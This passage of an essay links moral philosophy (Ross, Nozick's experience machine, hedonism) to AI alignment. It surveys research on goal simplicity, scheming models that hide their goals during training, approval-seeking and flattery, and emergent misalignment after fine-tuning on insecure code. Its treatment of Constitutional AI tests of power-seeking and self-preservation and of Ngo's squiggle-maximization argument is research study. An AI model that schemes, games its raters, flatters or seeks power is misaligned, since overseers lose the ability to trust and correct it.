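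Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, also applies this concern about overfitting to ethics, but distinguishes moral models from moral laws. A model predicts which acts are right, and can be useful even if it is false. For example, some utilitarians think the right act is the one that actually has the best results. Since nobody knows the results in advance, they can use "do what you expect to have the best results" as a model. This suggests a limit to the curve-fitting argument, because a simple rule may be the best guide for people with unreliable judgement even if the truth is complicated, just as a straight line can be the best summary of a few noisy points from a curve.

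### Ross and the facts

W. D. Ross, a British philosopher, thought that moral theorists were too eager to simplify. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he wrote that "loyalty to the facts" is worth more than "a hastily reached simplicity". His facts were the moral convictions of thoughtful people, who believe they have duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return kindness, treat people justly, help others, improve themselves and avoid doing harm. Any of these duties may give way to another in a particular case, and Ross offered no formula for deciding which.

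In one of Ross's examples, keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for the person it was made to, while breaking it would do 1,001 units for someone else. If only the total mattered, you should break it. Ross expected most people to reject this and to think that the promise counts for something apart from its results. A utilitarian can reply that broken promises damage trust, but Ross could include that damage in the calculation and set the totals one unit apart again.

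He was also a pluralist about what is good. He imagined two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other of vicious ones, and thought it obvious that the first was better. Hedonists have to say that the worlds are equally good. They can suggest that we prefer the first because virtuous people usually make others happier, and that we find it hard to ignore this even when told that the amounts of pleasure are equal.

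Pluralism has more adjustable parts than hedonism, so, like a curve with more parameters, it is more likely to fit the errors in our moral judgements. But Ross would not have accepted that the judgements he relied on contained many errors. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, notes that Ross considered the basic duties as self-evident as the axioms of mathematics. If our judgements about these duties are almost never wrong, a theory that contradicts those judgements is probably false, however elegant it is. Ross and the utilitarians therefore disagree partly about how often people's moral judgements are wrong.

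### The experience machine

The most famous argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You might feel you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were really floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You could choose a lifetime of the best possible experiences, and once inside you would not know you had chosen them. Nozick thought most people would refuse. He argued that we want to do certain things and be certain kinds of people, not just have the experience of it.

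Hedonists have several replies. Some people may refuse because they doubt that the machine would work, or worry about who would look after their children. Nozick told readers to ignore such problems, but they may not be able to. Others may refuse because they prefer what they are used to. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by asking people to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all their lives and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, only about half wanted to go. If contact with reality were all that mattered to people, nearly everyone should have wanted to leave.

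This result weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't reverse it. Many people chose to leave a pleasant life for an unknown one, which is hard to explain if they cared only about pleasure. Those who stayed may also have had motives other than pleasure, such as attachment to the people and projects they knew.

Hedonists can also reply that what people want may not be what is good for them. They can even explain why people want things other than pleasure. Someone who takes up the violin just for enjoyment will probably enjoy it less than someone who loves music. Similarly, a habit of caring about real friends and true beliefs tends to make people happier, and the habit may be too strong to set aside in a thought experiment. But a pluralist can agree that the habit is useful and still think that real friends are worth having for their own sake. The explanation shows only that we might have reacted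 to the thought experiment in the same way if hedonism were true.

Beckstead treats the experience machine as one data point, and thinks nobody who otherwise found hedonism plausible should reject it because of the machine alone. Inventing more machines adds little, because the same mistake could affect our judgements about all of them. Several different kinds of counterexample are much stronger evidence, so Ross's example of the two worlds, which involves virtue rather than illusion, is more useful to the pluralist.

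Sinhababu goes further and predicts that hedonism will keep feeling wrong even to hedonists, just as an optical illusion persists after we learn the truth. He may be right, but defenders of any strange theory could say the same. His reply is therefore only as strong as the separate argument that introspection supports hedonism and nothing else.

### Whether simplicity is evidence about morality

Scientists often have good reason to prefer a simple explanation. If two students hand in identical essays, they almost certainly worked together. Identical essays are very likely if they did, and nearly impossible if each wrote alone. Zhao suggests that a moral realist can reason in the same way. (He counts as a realist anyone who thinks that there are moral truths in a full sense, even if those truths depend on human minds.)

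Suppose we know that ten kinds of act are wrong, including injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness. If each kind could independently have been wrong or permissible, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible patterns, and only one matches what we know. If instead a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong, and there are 20 candidates for that feature, there are at most 20 possible patterns. If one candidate produces the known pattern, and the two views were equally likely beforehand, as were the possibilities within each, the odds favour the single-feature view by 1,024 to 20, or about 51 to 1.

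This result depends mostly on the assumption of equal odds. A pluralist might have thought from the start that each of the ten kinds of act was 90 per cent likely to be wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is then 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on the single-feature view, so the evidence favours pluralism by about 7 to 1. Zhao's argument works best against someone who says only that there are many duties and has no expectations about what they are.

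He agrees that realism does not automatically favour simple theories. Realists who think moral facts are part of the natural world may expect them to be simple because so much of nature is, while those who think moral facts are separate from nature have less reason to. A realist's expectations also depend on how confident they are in ordinary moral judgements.

Anti-realists, who deny that there are moral truths in this sense, can't say that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Zhao considers other reasons they might give and finds them weak:

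- *Simple theories are easier to use.* But most people make everyday moral judgements quickly and without a theory, whereas working out which act produces the most pleasure can be extremely hard.
- *It is unfair to draw distinctions we can't explain.* Shelly Kagan, a moral philosopher, gives the example of a slaveholder who relies on skin colour to decide when he must help someone. But most people think it is worse to drown someone than to let them drown, and would keep that distinction even if they could not derive it from a deeper one. Every theory has to stop explaining somewhere.
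- *Some people just like general principles.* The philosopher Jonathan Bennett said that he wanted to be guided by them so that his attitudes would form a whole. But moral judgements apply to other people too, and it would be overbearing to condemn someone because of a personal taste for tidiness.

Zhao concludes that anti-realists can make small revisions where their moral views conflict, but probably can't justify replacing much of ordinary morality with a neat theory. For them, a preference for simple principles is one preference among many. It may matter a lot to the person who has it, but it gives nobody else a reason to give up friendship for hedonism.

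Wei Dai has suggested several reasons why people simplify their morals. One is a useful habit of treating exceptions as mistakes. Our impressions of which shapes are bigger mostly agree with the mathematical idea of area, and when a few don't, we correct them. People may do the same with moral intuitions that don't fit a principle. Dai also thinks people may carry over a taste for simplicity from factual questions to moral ones.

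People might also state a simple morality because explicit thought is limited. To reason about our values step by step, we have to put them into words or symbols, and we can handle only so many of these at once, so we leave things out.

Status may also play a part. Dai suggests that moral philosophers compete for status among their colleagues by producing theories that are simple and fit many intuitions. In everyday life, people want to show that they hold the values their community approves of, and this is easier if those values are clear and short.

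These explanations are guesses, and even if they were correct, they would not show that a simple morality was false. But if mental limits and social rewards would lead people to simple principles whether or not those principles were true, their popularity among thoughtful people is weaker evidence that they are true. Sidgwick and utilitarians attracted by elegance have to take this seriously. It is less of a problem for Sinhababu, because he claims that pleasure is the only good we can know about, not that hedonism is more likely to be true because it is simple.

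### If hedonism is true

Suppose the hedonists are right, and an AI fills the reachable universe with hedonium that really feels as good as possible. Almost everyone else would call this a catastrophe, especially if it meant the end of humanity. For a hedonistic utilitarian, it would be close to the best thing that could happen.

A gamble shows the size of the disagreement. *No easy eutopia* uses gambles to define how much better one future is than another. The best achievable future is more than twice as good as an alternative if a coin toss between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the alternative. Suppose that a flourishing human civilization would contain one unit of pleasure and a hedonium universe would contain 1,000. Hedonists who rank gambles by their average pleasure, and count extinction as zero, would value a coin toss between hedonium and extinction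 at 500 units, so they should prefer it to guaranteed human flourishing. Someone who thinks that pleasure is worthless without people, friendship or freedom would consider both outcomes of the toss worthless.

People who expect simplicity to lead AI systems to maximize pleasure can therefore draw opposite conclusions. A pluralist would want to prevent that outcome, but a hedonist would worry more about engineers succeeding in giving AI systems ordinary human values. By these figures, the resulting future would contain only a thousandth of the possible pleasure.

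However, hedonism does not make every simple goal good. A universe of hydrogen or squiggles contains no pleasure, so hedonists and pluralists agree that it is worthless. Hedonists also need the system to have the right account of pleasure, which is hard to specify. Even if hedonism is true, that alone would not lead the system to adopt it.

Someone unsure which side is right might look for a compromise, such as a system that uses 99.9 per cent of its resources for hedonium and leaves the rest for a human civilization with friendship, art and freedom. Hedonists would lose at most a thousandth of what they wanted, and pluralists might get a great deal, if many human goods need only modest resources. Sinhababu's argument gives hedonists some reason to accept this, because he doubts the value of other goods without denying it. But a system that only maximized pleasure would not leave even that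 thousandth, and the compromise goal is longer because it has to describe both futures.

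## How existing concepts change the cost of a goal

Identifying something takes far less information when the listener already knows about it. A library with a million books can give each one a 20-bit catalogue number, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A long novel's number is no longer than a pamphlet's. A reader in the library can find the novel from its number, but someone without access to the shelves would need the whole text.

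Goals may be cheap to specify for the same reason. An advanced system will already have a world model, which probably covers people and what they care about. The description length that matters may then be:

K(goal | world model)

This is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal when the program can consult the world model for free. Computer scientists call it *conditional* description length. Apart from a small correction, it relates to the ordinary kind like this:

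K(world model and goal) ≈ K(world model) + K(goal | world model)

If every capable system needs roughly the same world model, the first term is the same for all of them, and only the second affects which goal is simplest. (Hubinger's sum works the same way if its last term counts only what the goal adds.)

The concepts a system already has can greatly change how much longer one goal's description is than another's. Suppose that worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes to specify, as in Arbital's illustration, and that some worthless goal takes only 10. The full descriptions differ by 7,920 bits. If a system already has both concepts among a million others, it can refer to each by a 20-bit number, and the gap is zero. If it has no concept of worthwhile happiness, it has to build one, and most of the gap returns.

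### Representing a concept and pointing at it

Carlsmith makes two rough estimates of these costs. One concerns how much of a network it takes to represent a concept at all. He starts with a language model of about a trillion parameters, which is his figure for GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. He assumes that at most 1 per cent of the parameters represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each needs at most about:

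10^12 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 10^6 parameters

So even if a rival goal took only one parameter, a system with no representation of honesty would save at most a millionth of the network's parameters. Carlsmith thinks this estimate is conservative.

The calculation gives an average. If honesty needed 50 times as many parameters as a typical concept on the list, it would need 50 million. The calculation also assumes that each concept has its own parameters, although a network can use the same ones for many concepts. But 50 million is only 0.005 per cent of a trillion, so these problems don't change the conclusion much.

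Carlsmith gives more weight to the fact that even a schemer has to understand what its trainers want, so it can't be made simpler by leaving out that concept. The relevant question is how much more it takes to turn a concept the system already has into its goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect, impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be the more complicated idea, but it's unclear why someone who understood both would need more machinery to pursue it than to pursue pleasure.

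Hubinger calls the extra part a *pointer*. It works like the instruction "go for that", where "that" picks out a concept in the world model without describing it again. Carlsmith also estimates the pointer's length. Suppose a world model contains 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15. Strings of 50 bits are long enough to give each concept a different one, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average. If each bit takes one parameter, and the goal the designers want has a pointer of about average length, switching to a rival goal can save at most 50 parameters out of a trillion.

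He doesn't put much weight on this picture, because networks may not contain anything like pointers, and he expects a careful version of the argument to be tricky to make.

How much a 50-bit difference matters also depends on why training favours simple goals. If it favours them because they leave parameters free for other uses, 50 spare parameters can hardly matter. But if training draws goals from a simplicity prior, a 50-bit advantage makes the rival goal 2^50 (about a thousand trillion) times as likely. Evidence from training could still overcome this. If each example provides half a bit of evidence for the intended goal, 100 examples cancel a 50-bit advantage, but a 7,920-bit advantage takes nearly 16,000.

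Carlsmith also gives a counterargument to his own view, which is that some concepts may take less information to point to than others. He imagines a numbered database in which pleasure is item 15 and *wabi-sabi* is item 125,355. In binary, the first number takes 4 digits and the second takes 17. This version of the argument depends on networks storing simple concepts where they are easy to look up, which nobody has shown.

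The argument doesn't need that assumption, as long as some pointers are shorter than others for whatever reason. Suppose the designers' goal is item 12,634 on the list and reward is item 35,364. Those numbers take 14 and 16 binary digits, while any of the first 100 items takes at most 7. Under a simplicity prior, a goal from the first 100 would be at least 128 times as likely as the intended one. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, so there is a good chance that one of them comes early in the list. However, the argument doesn't show which concepts come early.

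Pointers can also shorten the description of a goal that includes many goods. A list of goods takes longer to describe than pleasure, even in everyday language, because the description has to name each good separately. But if a system already has a single concept of a good life that combines the goods in sensible proportions, the description needs only one pointer to that concept.

### Values written without looking at people

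The complexity-of-value thesis concerns goals written "without further looking at humans", so Arbital exempts *meta* solutions, which add a level of indirection. For example, a system might ask questions when an instruction is ambiguous, or model a person's mind to work out what they meant. A system that understands people might therefore need only a short description of human values, even if writing them out in full would take a very long one. So even if the thesis is true, a simplicity bias need not work against good goals in such a system.

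But a person or training process still has to get the indirect instruction right. According to Arbital, nobody knows a simple rule that infers people's true values from observations of them. Mindermann and Armstrong fitted many absurd accounts to the same behaviour, which helps explain why such a rule is hard to find.

A commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that complexity is the main reason to point to values indirectly instead of writing them out. Even if everyone were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would be unwise to commit forever to one written definition of that aim, since it might contain a mistake. If the commenter is right, designers should prefer a pointer even for simple values, and the length of a description of human values matters less than whether the pointer picks out the right thing.

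The order in which a system learns matters too. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, so it already has many concepts that a goal could use when later training shapes how it responds to people. The CoinRun agents learned to recognise objects and to pursue them at the same time, so they had no existing concept of a coin. A goal adds more complexity to a system like that, because training has to build the concept as well as the pointer to it.

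### Knowing and wanting

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had already learned much of what such a pointer would need. He discusses earlier claims from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Nate Soares of MIRI had used the story of Mickey Mouse telling a magic broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room because the order leaves out everything else Mickey cares about.

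Barnett points out that GPT-4 usually does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. It also gives those answers to anyone who asks, whereas a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. So engineers could soon describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it is good, and use the answer as a value function. Barnett expects this to work about as well as an ordinary person's judgement, but says the problem is not completely solved.

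Once the language model is available, Barnett's value function is very short, because the program does little more than ask the model whether an outcome is good. He quotes an Arbital entry that partly anticipated this by suggesting that a rule for finding human values from evidence could be much shorter than the values themselves, though every formal proposal up to 2017 had quickly failed.

The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from wanting it. MIRI's example is that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasant don't start to object to contraception. Barnett agrees, and his essay does not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values, but he disagrees about what MIRI used to claim. Soares has said that most of the difficulty lies in pointing a powerful system at anything, and that choosing the target is a much smaller part. Barnett reads MIRI's earlier work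 as treating both as hard.

A short pointer to human values is also not enough to make them a likely goal. If a million concepts each have a 20-bit pointer, human values are as simple a goal as any of the others, but a random choice would pick them only once in a million times. Existing concepts remove the handicap of complexity, but something else, such as training data, has to make human values more likely than the rest.

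In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett allows that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, but he makes the bolder claim that its good behaviour more plausibly generalizes naturally, as we would expect a person's to. He adds that this doesn't immediately imply that smarter systems will be easy to align. Good answers in ordinary conversations are some evidence for his view, but a system that wanted approval would probably give them too.

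People on the two sides also sometimes mean different things by "human values". One meaning is what people say they value, which a model can learn from text because text is full of such statements. Another is what people would value after ideal reflection. Nobody has written that down, so a model would have to work it out.

### Near neighbours

Developers often train language models using *raters*, people who compare answers and choose the better one. A capable model will probably have separate concepts of what is good for people, what people approve of and what raters reward. Suppose the pointers to these concepts take 20, 19 and 18 bits. A simplicity prior then makes the last goal only four times as likely as the first. A little evidence could outweigh that, so which goal the system ends up with depends mostly on the training data.

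The data may favour the wrong goal. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers and mistakenly choose a flattering answer over a true one in 20 of them. In the other 980, the raters prefer the better answer, so those pairs don't distinguish between seeking their approval and seeking the better answer. If a system that seeks approval is 32 times as likely to give the flattering answer as one that seeks the better answer, each mistake favours the approval goal by 5 bits. The 20 mistakes favour it by 100 bits, or about 10^30 to 1.

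More examples helped the intended goal catch up with a simpler rival in the earlier calculation, but here more examples of the same kind put it further behind. Perfect raters would solve only part of the problem, because their examples would fit both goals equally well, as CoinRun's original training levels did.

Goals of almost the same length can lead to very different futures. A doctor who wants her patients to be healthy and one who wants them to be pleased with her may act alike in most appointments. But a very powerful system that wanted approval could get it in other ways, such as by changing what people approve of.

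Barnett's proposed value function also resembles a different goal, because the outcomes that a language model rates as good are not quite the same as the outcomes that are good. The difference may be harmless when a person asks for advice, but a system that searched billions of plans for the one with the highest rating would probably find cases where the model was wrong. There may be many more similar goals, such as what is good for people alive today, or what people would approve of if they knew more. If 100 such goals were equally easy to specify and fitted the data equally well, the intended one would have a 1 per cent chance of being the one learned.

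### One general principle against many specific ones

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a large language model could work from one broad moral principle, like "do what's best for humanity", instead of a list of more specific ones. Their models are now several generations old.

The method has five steps:

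1. A language model writes questions that might reveal an undesirable trait.
2. Another model gives two answers to each question.
3. A model with 175 billion parameters reads a written principle and chooses the better answer.
4. These choices train a *preference model*, which gives any answer a score.
5. The scores serve as rewards for training an assistant.

One preference model learned from specific principles, four for each of five traits: the desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of its own, and a tendency to take risks. A second learned from the general principle, using 97,706 questions. The researchers then tested both models on nine sets of questions, most with about 1,000 questions each. Every question had one harmless answer and one risky answer.

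The general version did reasonably well on all nine sets and almost matched the specific version on some. It did worst on statements about wanting an identity, where it picked the harmless answer nearly 60 per cent of the time and guessing would score 50 per cent. It also recognised ordinary harmful answers better than a preference model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, even though its own training had not targeted such answers.

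The "single" principle had nine wordings, and the researchers picked one at random for each comparison. Several mention risks to humanity or an AI that puts its own interests first, which are close to the traits tested. The wordings therefore gave the model more guidance than the phrase "do what's best for humanity" suggests.

When the researchers trained preference models of five sizes on the same choices, the general principle worked well for these traits only at 175 billion parameters, though some smaller models recognised ordinary harm quite well. This is roughly what one would expect if a larger network already had the relevant concepts and a smaller one would have had to build them. But larger networks are better at many things, so the result doesn't show that existing concepts made the difference.

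The researchers also trained an assistant on the general principle together with human judgements of helpfulness. It was nearly as harmless as an assistant trained on more specific rules about harm, and expressed less desire for power, wealth or survival. An assistant trained without the helpfulness data became evasive after about 250 steps. When asked whether it had a right to its own identity, it answered that it was not designed to have opinions about anything. Evasiveness is another concept close to doing good, because noncommittal answers rarely threaten humanity.

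Kundu and colleagues claim only that their models make fewer statements of certain kinds, not that the models have desires. They also call it a "potentially huge problem" that the AI decides what "good for humanity" means. Its interpretation will depend on its training text, and will probably differ between languages and periods. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before deployment. A short principle relies on details stored in the network, which are harder to inspect than a written list.

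### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of training can also change how a model behaves on subjects the training never covered. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took language models that generally behaved well and *fine-tuned* them (trained them further) on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

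Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that in the original experiment 20 per cent of answers were bad on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, did not have this effect. Experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected, according to Turner, Soligo and colleagues in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*.

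Conditional description length may explain this. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice. The model could learn to give bad advice about everything, or to give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else. Both rules fit the medical examples, but the narrow rule needs an extra condition to specify the subject. If that condition takes 20 bits, a simplicity prior makes the broad rule about a million times as likely as the narrow one.

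Bad examples from four different subjects should make the gap larger, because the narrow rule then has to list all four. In a similar result, Nadaf found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects produced more broad misbehaviour than training on each subject separately and merging the results.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions more directly. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), they found that the broad solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the network fits the data well, and stable if the fit survives small disturbances. A broad rule that mostly reuses existing concepts would plausibly do well on both, though neither measures description length.

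According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found ways to fine-tune a model towards a narrow solution, without the broad effect, by adding a penalty based on *KL divergence*, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the penalty applies to the model's answers on other subjects, it makes training favour the narrow rule, which the bad examples alone don't do.

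A very small change to a model's parameters can also produce the broad change in behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* notes that researchers have done this with a single *rank-1 adapter*, the smallest version of a common tool for fine-tuning. A network stores many of its parameters in large grids. A rank-1 adapter changes a whole grid using one number per row and one per column, so 10,240 numbers can alter a 5,120 by 5,120 grid of about 26 million entries. It is hard to see how so few numbers could teach a model to be reckless on many subjects unless they mostly activated something it had already learned.

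Zhang and colleagues looked for a less harmful solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. They looked for runs that learned the financial data at least as well but behaved better elsewhere. Once they tested the models on enough questions, they found no meaningful difference. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions with the same problem, so the search doesn't rule out that ordinary training could reach a better one.

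### What the bad examples change

Nadaf tested whether this kind of training uses a character that the model can already represent. He ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the network's internal activity reflected how the instruction described the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay in similar directions, overlapping about 650 times as much as random directions would.

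Nadaf then blocked these directions during fine-tuning. This reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to a model without bad training produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4 per cent of answers.

These results support the idea that fine-tuning uses an existing character, but they come from one model, and blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf also had trouble reproducing the original contrast. In one comparison, between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were bad after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8 per cent after training on the educational version. At least for this model, these rates don't clearly support the view that the intention behind the code makes the difference.

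The change of character may also be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to portray a range of distinct characters, as well as moving it toward a worse one. Zhang and colleagues consider whether further training makes a model forget some of its earlier safety training. They fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The lowest-rated answers caused more broad misbehaviour, but even the highest-rated ones caused some, which should not have happened if the models had merely inferred their character from the examples.

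A model can start behaving worse without losing its concept of good behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a model with 70 billion parameters whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent after training on risky financial advice. Its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers had previously found a direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponded to honesty. Shifting the altered model's activity in that direction raised its honesty score to between 74.6 and 79.4 per cent and reduced its rate of misaligned answers to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent. The altered model evidently still had something like a concept of honesty, although it acted on it less.

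### Which kinds of character are cheap

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how readily two kinds of character spread. They fine-tuned five models of between 7 and 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter people, using questions about one subject, and then asked about others. They found an approximate relationship:

z(other subjects) ≈ α + β × z(trained subject)

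Here z is the rate of the behaviour after a standard transformation that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The intercept α sets the starting level, and the slope β measures how much the behaviour increases on another subject as the model learns it on the trained one. For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, a single line fitted the results from the five models well.

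Limiting the size of the fine-tuning adapter and penalizing large parameters, two common ways of discouraging complicated solutions, hardly changed the slopes for unsafe advice. Changing only the last three layers lowered them. For one model trained on medical questions and tested on questions about extreme sports, the slope was 0.82 when all layers changed, 0.69 when only the last three did and 1.15 when only the first three did. The breadth of what a model learns therefore depends on which layers change, and a description of the goal in words would leave that out.

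Flattery spread even more easily. A model that flattered people on legal questions did so about as often on financial ones, and it made little difference which layers the researchers changed. This is worrying if wanting approval is close to wanting what is good for people. But flattery may spread partly because the same manner of speaking suits any subject, whereas unsafe advice has to be unsafe in a different way for each one. Nadaf found a similar difference inside the network, where contrasts of style overlapped more between subjects than contrasts between reckless and careful speakers did.

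The concepts that the models seem to adopt easily in these experiments are ones people would recognise, such as recklessness, honesty and flattery. None of the models showed a goal like maximizing hydrogen. This isn't surprising for networks that learned from human writing, which contains many reckless advisers and flatterers and very few hydrogen maximizers. The results are therefore little evidence about a system that learned from something else. The experiments also measured answers to questions, so a model that often gave reckless advice did not necessarily have a long-term goal of doing harm.

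Good behaviour can spread in the same way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated ones, perhaps because the training moved it toward a generally truthful character. Kundu and colleagues found that their preference model for five specific traits also learned to give lower scores to answers that showed narcissism, psychopathy or manipulativeness, though it had not been trained on those traits. If a model already has concepts of both an honest adviser and a reckless one, a few thousand examples of either may be enough to make it act like that character on subjects the examples don't cover.

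## Whether reflection makes goals simpler

A system may get its first goals from training and later revise them through reflection. People sometimes revise their goals this way. Someone who grows up valuing honesty and kindness for their own sake may ask what they have in common. If she decides that both usually make people better off, she may start to treat them as rules of thumb for maximizing welfare.

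Richard Ngo called this process *value systematization* in 2023, defining it as learning to represent one's previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader values. He compares it to how Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. One reader objected that nobody would call general relativity simple. Ngo replied that it is simpler than Newton's theory plus a special adjustment for Mercury's orbit, but he admitted that the relevant kind of simplicity is hard to pin down.

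Systematization can change a person's values a great deal without changing her ordinary behaviour. Someone who has become a utilitarian still tells the truth on most days, because lies usually do harm, but she now lies when that would do slightly more good than telling the truth.

Ngo thinks that people who reflect on their values trade simplicity against *conservatism* (keeping the values they already have). Utilitarians give simplicity unusual weight. Hardly anyone wants it in other areas; few people, for example, try to derive their taste in food from a principle. Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls *value concretization*. For example, an AI that wanted resources might end up wanting only money if it went through further training in which money was the only resource.

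Ngo suggests that an AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources might systematize these into a desire for power over the world. A commenter found it more plausible that an AI would want power only as a means, as political movements do. Ngo replied that training probably rewards an AI for things like gathering resources, so it could come to want them for their own sake.

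### An argument in three premises

In 2024, Ngo used this idea to reconstruct Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AI systems to fill the universe with squiggles. The argument has three premises:

1. As minds become more intelligent, they compress their representations more.
2. The simplest goals resemble squiggle-maximization, because they add up over separate parts of the world and apply very broadly.
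3. As AI systems become more intelligent, their goals will therefore drift toward squiggle-maximization.

Ngo says he is not claiming to endorse this argument, or even that Yudkowsky would. He wanted a version that made sense to him, and he followed it with a list of objections.

The first premise rests on the idea that intelligence is largely the ability to find patterns. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph can remember "cat" and whatever details the word leaves out, instead of every dot of colour. Scientific laws summarise much larger bodies of data in the same way.

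Training might not prevent the drift in a schemer. An AI that made squiggles would earn less reward than one that did its job, but a schemer would behave well whatever it ultimately wanted. If its behaviour barely depends on its final goal, training could keep simplifying that goal without visibly changing that behaviour.

Ngo had described a process that might work the other way. If a schemer's hidden goal rarely affects its actions, the simplest change may be to remove that goal and let the system care directly about what it has been pretending to care about. Both accounts assume a hidden goal and a pressure to simplify, and nobody has shown which would describe a real system.

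Ngo also cites hedonistic utilitarians as people whose values have already moved in this direction. He says, without giving data, that sympathy for their view is strongly correlated with intelligence, which he finds somewhat worrying. Even if the correlation exists, it may only mean that intelligent people are more likely to study philosophy.

### Compressed knowledge is slow to use

Ngo first objects to the claim that intelligent minds compress what they know. Chemists could in principle work out all of chemistry from the basic laws of particle physics, but this is so slow that they memorize many facts about chemicals.

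His example is a park ranger who knows a lot about the animals in her park and then learns the theory of evolution. Suppose she knows 1,000 facts of 100 bits each, and the theory takes 5,000 bits and lets her derive 600 of them. She could then forget those 600 and cut what she stores from 100,000 bits to 45,000. But she needs the facts at hand, so she keeps them all, and learning the simplifying theory increases the total to 105,000 bits.

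Ngo therefore replaces compression with *systematicity*, roughly the extent to which a mind could rederive its detailed knowledge from a few simple high-level ideas. He compares a compressed mind to a company with few employees, and a systematic mind to a company with few competing centres of power. He thinks more intelligent minds will tend to be more systematic, though he says nobody can yet justify this rigorously.

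This preserves part of the argument, because a utilitarian can keep every rule she learned as a child for quick answers and still have a simple ultimate goal. But it also weakens the link with description length. If a mind keeps all its old rules anyway, a simpler ultimate goal saves it little or no space. The reason for simplifying has to be that a systematic mind works better, and it is less clear that this would favour squiggles, since a mind can be organised around a single goal that is itself complicated.

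### Whether conflicting goals need a simpler one

Reflection may simplify beliefs but not goals, because only beliefs have to match the world. An AI that understands human concepts could therefore keep using complicated ones in its goals, however simple its theory of physics became.

One of Ngo's two replies is that goals and beliefs are hard to separate. Wanting money to travel is much the same as believing that money would help one travel. Even wanting something for its own sake resembles believing that it would be good, in some vague sense. If a mind has no clear boundary between goals and beliefs, a process that tidies its beliefs will probably affect its goals too.

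This seems right about people, who revise their moral opinions much as they revise their other opinions. But, as with the paperclip-maker, it is unclear what observation could show someone that her ultimate goal isn't worth pursuing.

His other reply is that an agent with conflicting goals needs some procedure for choosing between them, or it will act incoherently. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also keep running into borderline cases. If it settled 1,000 of these separately, each with a yes or a no, it would add 1,000 bits to its goals. A 50-bit principle that settled them all would be far simpler.

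Readers questioned whether conflict really requires this. One asked why an agent couldn't just follow whichever value felt stronger at the moment, as people do all the time. Another pointed out that people who live by several moral rules don't freeze when the rules conflict. They hesitate and then choose, so they behave as if they were adding up scores:

total = (weight 1 × value 1) + (weight 2 × value 2)

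An agent can settle conflicts between its values by weighting them, without finding one value that explains the others. With six values, it needs only five relative weights. At 10 bits each, the weights take 50 bits, as many as the principle in the example above, and the agent keeps all six values.

Ngo responds that weights do not help when the values themselves are vague. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, but would not push a man in front of it to save five. Many of the same people say it makes no moral difference whether you act with a lever or with your hands. Such a person has to decide what counts as killing before she can weigh "don't kill" against anything. When two rules clash, small changes in the weights can also reverse the answer.

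His point about vagueness is good, but a value can become more precise without becoming simpler. A court that hears hundreds of cases about what counts as theft makes the law of theft clearer and also longer.

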